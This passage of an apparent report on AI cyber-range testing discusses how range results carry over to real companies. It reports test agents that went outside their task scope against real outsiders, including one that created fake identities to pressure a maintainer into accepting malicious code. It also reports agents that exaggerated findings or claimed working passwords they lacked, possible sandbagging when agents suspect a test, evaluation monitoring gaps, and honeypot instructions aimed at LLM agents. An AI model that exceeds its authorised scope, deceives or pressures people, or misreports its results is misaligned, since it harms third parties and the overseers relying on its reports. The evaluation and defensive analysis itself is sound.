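In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

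The agents already had internet access, so they had not escaped. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters. OpenAI explains that AISI considered the OpenAI model's actions unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and weren't necessary for the task.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

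Evaluators should exclude the runs with the faulty prompt from the capability score, whether the agent succeeded or failed. They should still include these runs in the record of unsanctioned behaviour, because the agent's actions affected real people regardless of the prompt.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The gap is large, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to use its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one sustained line of activity. The evaluators could give each agent a fresh copy of the range, but they couldn't reset what earlier agents had left on the internet.

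The activity began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test system through a network that hides the origin of traffic, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. General security monitoring caught the problem because the evaluation itself had no real-time monitoring.

### Containment and its cost in realism

AISI promised three changes. It would add detailed network controls to its ranges, so that evaluators have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It would monitor runs in real time, with the ability to flag or block actions outside the task. It would also redesign its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, and add extra checks that each task has a working solution.

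By 1 October, AISI had made these changes with support from the NCSC, but described the work as a first phase. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Those tests were simulations, so evaluators can study this behaviour without involving real people.

Other evaluators had similar incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the company's test environments had internet access by mistake, and that some models then took offensive action in the real world. A written isolation policy is therefore not enough. Before each run, the evaluator should check from inside the range that nothing outside it is reachable.

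Some specialists still want tests connected to the internet. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes a debate over the practice, after models from at least three firms had breached real victims. It calls connected testing a major shift because technology companies have traditionally isolated the places where they run dangerous software. AISI, however, describes its own settings as common practice in tests of advanced AI. There seems to be no settled view in either tradition of what a capable agent should be allowed to reach.

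An agent cut off from the internet can't do things that a real attacker would, such as download a missing tool, read the manual for an unfamiliar product or search public code for company passwords. The agent may also infer from the missing connection that it is in a test, although isolated ranges can reveal this in other ways too. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures.

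A builder can restore some of this with local copies of tools, manuals and websites. The wholesale company's range could include an imitation code-sharing site with a few of its employees' projects. The builder can remove published solutions from the local copies and start every run with the same set. But the copies contain only what the builder thought to include, so an agent that would have found an unexpected tool online will look weaker than it is.

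The most direct way to measure the loss would be to run the same range with and without the local copies, since comparing either with the open internet would bring back the original danger. If the copies raised an agent's success rate from 40% to 60%, an evaluator would need nearly 100 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (calculated for a two-sided test at the 5% level). With ten runs in each, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

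## Judging what a range result says about a real enterprise

An evaluator who repeats a test often enough can describe fairly precisely how an agent behaves in one range. But a security manager wants to know what the agent would do to a company, which has far more computers, employees using them, and perhaps a team that reads the alerts. Some of these differences make a company easier to attack than a range and others make it harder, so no single correction can turn a range result into a prediction for a company.

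### How a range differs from a company

The table below shows how each difference would probably bias the results of a small range without users or live defenders. "Too low" means that the figure measured on the range is lower than it would be at the company.

| Difference in the company | Share of surfaces missed | Honeypot triggers | Warning logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more hosts and applications | Too low: the agent has less to search | Too high, if the company has no more traps than the range | Too low: the agent has less to scan |
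| Ordinary users at work | Not tested: passwords and documents that staff leave lying around | Too conclusive: staff can also touch a trap | Too easy to spot among so few other records |
| Faster patching | Too low: old flaws are easier to find | Too low: an agent with no easy way in tries more hosts | Too low: fewer attacks fail |
| Central login systems | Not tested: routes through staff accounts | Not tested: fake accounts | Too high: a stolen login looks like ordinary work |
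| Cloud services | Not tested: mistakes in cloud permissions | Not tested: fake cloud keys | Unclear: depends on the company's cloud monitoring |
| Staff who respond to alerts | Too low: nobody ends the search early | Too high: the first trigger might have ended the attack | Too high, for the same reason |
| Fewer traps per host | Slightly too high: traps use up the agent's time | Too high | Too high: fewer traps raise fewer warnings |

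These are judgements, and the opposite would hold for some companies. For example, if a company patches more slowly than the range's builder did, all three entries in that row change direction.

A larger company gives an agent more flaws to miss, but also more ways in, and an attacker needs only one. GPT-5.5 exploited 16% of the AgentCyberRange web flaws in an average run. If a company had ten flaws of similar difficulty and the agent's chances on each were independent, it would exploit at least one of them in about 83% of runs (1 − 0.8394¹⁰). A high miss rate is therefore a serious problem for a company that uses the agent to check its own website, but it offers little protection against an attacker who uses the same agent.

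### What AgentCyberRange leaves out

Liu and colleagues say they did not evaluate phishing, attacks on Windows domains, misuse of cloud permissions, attacks through a supplier, or social engineering (manipulating people).

A recent exercise shows how much of an intrusion these omissions can cover. CISA had a team of human testers attack two organisations at once, a government services body and a water company. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes the route into the government body. A web application still had its default passwords, which let the team send email from an internal address. The team used that address to phish staff, gained four workstations, took over the Windows domain and found long-lived keys to cloud services.

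AgentCyberRange could have tested the first of these steps, since six of its 110 web flaws are weak passwords. Its scope excluded the phishing, the Windows takeover and anything an attacker might do with the cloud keys. A high or low score on AgentCyberRange therefore doesn't show whether an agent could help an attacker with the rest of such a route.

The same exercise is good evidence of how much staffed monitoring varies. At one organisation, staff caught the first malicious file and disconnected each infected machine within 2 to 20 minutes. Nobody responded at the other organisation, where thousands of false alarms had buried the real ones. The testers read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

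*CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the testers gained control of the Windows domain at both organisations, although one security team had quickly contained the initial intrusion. Even a perfectly realistic range could have represented only one of these organisations. An evaluator who stopped measuring at the first successful response would also have recorded a successful defence and missed the later domain compromise.

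### Why a trigger rate doesn't carry over

Suppose a company has 2,000 hosts, two of which are honeypots, and an agent touches 40 hosts at random. The probability that it avoids both honeypots is (1,960 × 1,959) / (2,000 × 1,999), or about 96%. If any contact counts as a trigger, the agent has about a 4% chance of triggering at least one (calculation).

In a 20-host range with the same two honeypots, an agent that touched only eight hosts had a 65% chance of triggering at least one. A company that bought two honeypots on the strength of that figure would have a much lower chance in its own network. To reach 65%, it would have to wait until the agent had touched about 820 hosts, or install about 50 honeypots (calculations).

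An agent's preference for honeypots is more likely to carry over to a real enterprise than its trigger rate. If it attacked honeypots twice as often as ordinary decoy hosts in the range and kept that preference in the company, its chance of a trigger would rise from 4% to about 8% (calculation). The preference depends on the bait, so the company should use the honeypot product from the test or run its own test with the product it has.

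All of this assumes that the agent wanders. Real intruders use the passwords and documents they find to reach something valuable, and a trap on that route can catch them even in a very large network. Ghifiardi's canary credential caught the agent in 19 of 20 sessions because it was where the agent was already looking. For the wholesale company, a fake password on the file server may be more useful than several extra honeypots elsewhere.

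### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI has tested successive models on harder and harder ranges, and its results show how quickly claims about what agents can't do go out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI described the network as small and weakly defended, and limited its conclusion to similar networks where the attacker already has access.

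The same model could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model then solved both ranges. The results for Zero Energy came in December. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it.

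| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

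An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, leaving it with 11, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting the stopped run as a failure would lower its rate only to 92% (calculated as 11 of 12). Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

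Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows login systems for its corporate, management and research networks, and administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts. The agent started on a machine with network access but no company login. It had to obtain a stored, scrambled form of the research network's main administrator password, and AISI told it only this goal.

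AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the builders did not plant an attack route, so AISI could not have known beforehand that the task was possible, and the agents had to find weaknesses that experts had failed to remove. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that specialists had reviewed the network's security design. This makes the Zero Energy result much stronger evidence about competently run companies than the result on The Last Ones.

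Other conditions made the attack easier. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones from AISI's technical report:

| Condition | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Shows what the model can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get from it |
| Automated protection on the hosts, but no person or AI agent responding | An agent could continue after an alert |
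| One Windows protection for passwords was off, because it worked poorly in the simulation | Probably made the goal easier to reach |
| Updates dated from before September 2026 | Newer fixes were missing |
| A mistake in the router's settings | The agent could pose as a machine inside the network |
| No cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems | Could help or hinder the agent |

The router mistake is the most awkward of these. It let the agent reach protected internal services without first taking over one of the outer hosts, which in effect gave it an internal foothold AISI hadn't intended. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once inside than of whether they can break in. The mistake can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably with the same router.

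The last row describes a disadvantage for the agent, though it is easy to misread as another advantage. Old systems and careless users are often an attacker's best way in, and Zero Energy had neither. A typical company has better monitoring than this range in some respects and a much messier network. AISI points out that a network with no cloud services is unusual today.

The missing defender matters because the attacks were slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, while the better security team in CISA's exercise disconnected machines within 20 minutes. Such a team would have had most of a day to find the agents if they set off clear alerts early on, but the extra time would not have helped if they set off none.

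Zorz gives the typical time, tokens and cost of a run but not the number of warnings or alerts. Software on the range's hosts should have recorded some of the agents' activity, so AISI may be able to supply these figures without new runs. Companies would learn more from the time of the first alert in each of the 23 successful runs than from another success rate.

### What happens to the June finding

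Liu and colleagues reported in June that agents miss hidden attack surfaces. Zero Energy makes it hard to treat this as a lasting weakness of AI agents. Both Astra models found routes that nobody had planted, and AISI says they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

The models tested in June weren't weak for their time. GPT-5.5, the best of them, solved The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did. But AgentCyberRange stopped every run after two hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted almost eight times that long and used about twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5 used per AgentCyberRange network (calculations). Some of the difference in results may come from the extra time and money spent on each run.

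The two results also measure different things. AgentCyberRange counts how many of 110 known flaws an agent exploits, while an agent can solve Zero Energy by finding a single route. GPT-6.2 Astra could have missed most of the weaknesses in Zero Energy and still scored 12 out of 12. Nobody knows how many weaknesses there were, so a miss rate can't be calculated from that score.

A company should therefore stop relying on agents to overlook its hidden pages and forgotten hosts. It still can't assume that an agent used to check its network will find everything. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on AgentCyberRange, once with the original limits and once with a full day per network, would show how much of the June finding still holds.

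The noise that Liu and colleagues observed may persist longer as models improve. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved far more of its real-product challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the two models scored almost the same on its short evasion tasks, 52% and 51%. Those tasks don't measure how many warnings a model triggers in a network, but the scores suggest that a model can become much better at breaking in without becoming much better at avoiding detection.

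### Agents on real networks

The best direct comparison with people is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten professionals and several AI agents tested a university network of about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester.

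This network was about 50 times the size of all eight AgentCyberRange networks combined (calculation: 8,000/156), with real users and real mistakes. Size alone clearly didn't stop the agent. ARTEMIS could work on several targets at once, an advantage in a large network that would hardly be visible in a range of 20 hosts. It also struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface, which testers would miss in a range built around command-line tools.

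Like the Zero Energy results, this comparison gives no miss rate. It is also weak evidence about detection, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through flagged activity they would normally have stopped.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* provides better evidence on that point. Staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a copy of the institute's own cloud research platform. The copy had the same defences as the original but held no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's work.

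One model found a five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The route was a hidden attack surface on a system built by people who test AI attackers, and it belongs to a category that AgentCyberRange leaves out.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to gain other credentials and unexpected network traffic. Whether a company would have received any alerts about this agent therefore depends on which system it used. AISI gives no counts and doesn't say how far the agent had got when the first warning appeared, so we can't tell whether a defender would have had time to act.

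### A real campaign

Evidence from actual attacks is scarcer than evidence from tests, because criminals and spies don't publish their results. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors. In a study of how to detect such attacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that the group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work.

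Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group succeeded in a small number of cases. People still made a handful of important decisions in each attack. Most range tests have no human helper, so they may understate the danger in that respect. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker.

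The campaign also shows why a low success rate on a range can mislead: a range measures one attempt on one network, but an attacker can make many. If an agent had a 10% chance against each company, an attacker who tried 30 companies would expect three successes and have a 96% chance of at least one (calculation, assuming independent attempts).

Anthropic detected the campaign by monitoring how its customers used the model. A range that records warnings only inside the network doesn't measure this kind of detection. An attacker who runs an open model on private computers would avoid such monitoring, and the victims' own records would then matter much more.

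Anthropic reports that Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. The other two cases show a milder form of the same problem. Nine of ARTEMIS's findings (82%) were valid, so about two of its 11 reports were wrong (calculation). In AISI's cloud exercise, the models that read source code produced the most "critical" warnings, but an experienced engineer found many of them less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit.

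A range's verifier discards false claims, but an attacker or a company has to check each one by hand, and range scores mostly leave out that work. AISI found that reading source code, the easiest method to set up, took the most human time in the end. An evaluator could make a range more informative by publishing the number of false reports alongside the successes.

### Honeypots that watch for agents

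A honeypot on the public internet can in principle show how often agents attack real systems. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set one up for its *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). The fake server contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. The researchers also measured response times, since a model usually responds faster than a person.

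In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts. Eight of them, or about one in a million (calculation), appeared to come from AI agents. This rate is weak evidence about today's attackers, because the trial took place before the GTG-1002 campaign and before Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or the Astra models existed.

The count of eight possible agents would be hard to interpret even if it were recent. It leaves out any agent that ignored the hidden text, and the millions of other attempts came largely from simple programs that attack every address they can find. A careful group that chose 30 targets would probably never have touched the server. The count is a lower bound for one server, so it can't confirm or contradict the trigger rates from a range.

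Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that policymakers still lack the data to judge how common such attacks are. They want operators of existing honeypots to start collecting data on agents, and governments to fund honeypots designed for them. They also expect attacking agents to vary their methods and blend in with companies' legitimate AI tools. If they are right, warnings will become harder to interpret as more companies give their staff AI agents, and a range without such tools will overstate how visible an attacker is.

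### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently in a range than in a company because it realises where it is. AISI (2026) reports that OpenClaw, a sandboxed open-source agent, identified the institute by name, worked out who a human operator was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

A range contains many clues that it is not a real enterprise. Every file on a simulated wholesale company's server might have the same creation date, the mailboxes might contain no recent messages, and the agent might be told that all its actions are authorised. The company might also appear large and well kept but show no sign of any employees.

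An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could push the results in either direction. If it treats the range as a puzzle with a solution, it may search for longer than it would in a real network and so miss fewer attack surfaces. It may also make less effort to avoid detection, which would produce more warning logs. It might attack a honeypot because it assumes that every host is part of the puzzle, or avoid it because it expects tests to contain traps. An agent might also hold back to hide its abilities, in which case every measure of them would be too low.

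An agent that suspects it is being tested can still behave realistically. According to Anthropic, the GTG-1002 attackers used Claude against real organisations while telling it that it worked for a legitimate security company and was doing defensive testing. For this kind of misuse, the AgentCyberRange prompt, which says that everything is authorised, may be fairly close to what a real attacker would write.

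A range is a worse match for a real enterprise when an evaluator wants to know what an agent would do on its own initiative, or whether it would refuse once it understood that the victims were real. A range can answer those questions only if the agent finds the setting believable.

Evaluators can search the records for remarks about being in a test, but comparing runs with and without such remarks can be misleading. An agent that gets further into the network sees more clues, so runs with these remarks will tend to be more successful even if suspicion has no effect. It is better to build two versions of the same range, with the same attack chain, traps and sensors. One version of the wholesale company could have identical file dates and empty mailboxes, and the other could have simulated staff, old messages and files that changed over several years.

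If the agent voiced suspicion less often in the second version but triggered just as many honeypots, the original trigger rate would look more trustworthy. The simulated staff would also add ordinary records to the logs, so the evaluator should count only the warnings that the agent caused.

### Claims that a range result can and cannot support

The most defensible claims are about what an agent did under stated conditions. Constantin reports, for example, that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Such a threshold concerns what a model can do, so a few clean successes are strong evidence that the model meets it. Claims about a particular company also need evidence from that company.

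| Claim | Does a range result support it? | What else would be needed |
|---|---|---|
| This agent can take over a network like this one | Yes; one genuine success is enough | A clear account of the starting position and defences |
| This agent is better than that one | Yes, for this range, if both had the same conditions and enough runs | Other ranges, to see whether the ranking holds |
| This agent missed 84% of the planted flaws | Yes, for that model, prompt and budget | A new test for each new model |
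| This agent would overlook 84% of our flaws | No | A test on the company's own systems, and even then the total is unknown |
| AI agents can't find a route that nobody planted | No; Zero Energy contradicts it | – |
| Two honeypots would catch this agent in 65% of attacks on us | No | The company's own number of hosts, traps and likely routes |
| This agent can't work quietly | Only if it had a reason and enough time to be quiet | Counts of warnings with and without a penalty |
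| Our security team would stop this agent | No | An exercise with the company's own staff, sensors and ordinary traffic |
| Any customer could do this with the released model | No, if the safeguards were off | The same test on the public version |
| This agent would behave the same way if the victims were real | No | Versions of the range that differ in how believable they are, and records from real attacks |
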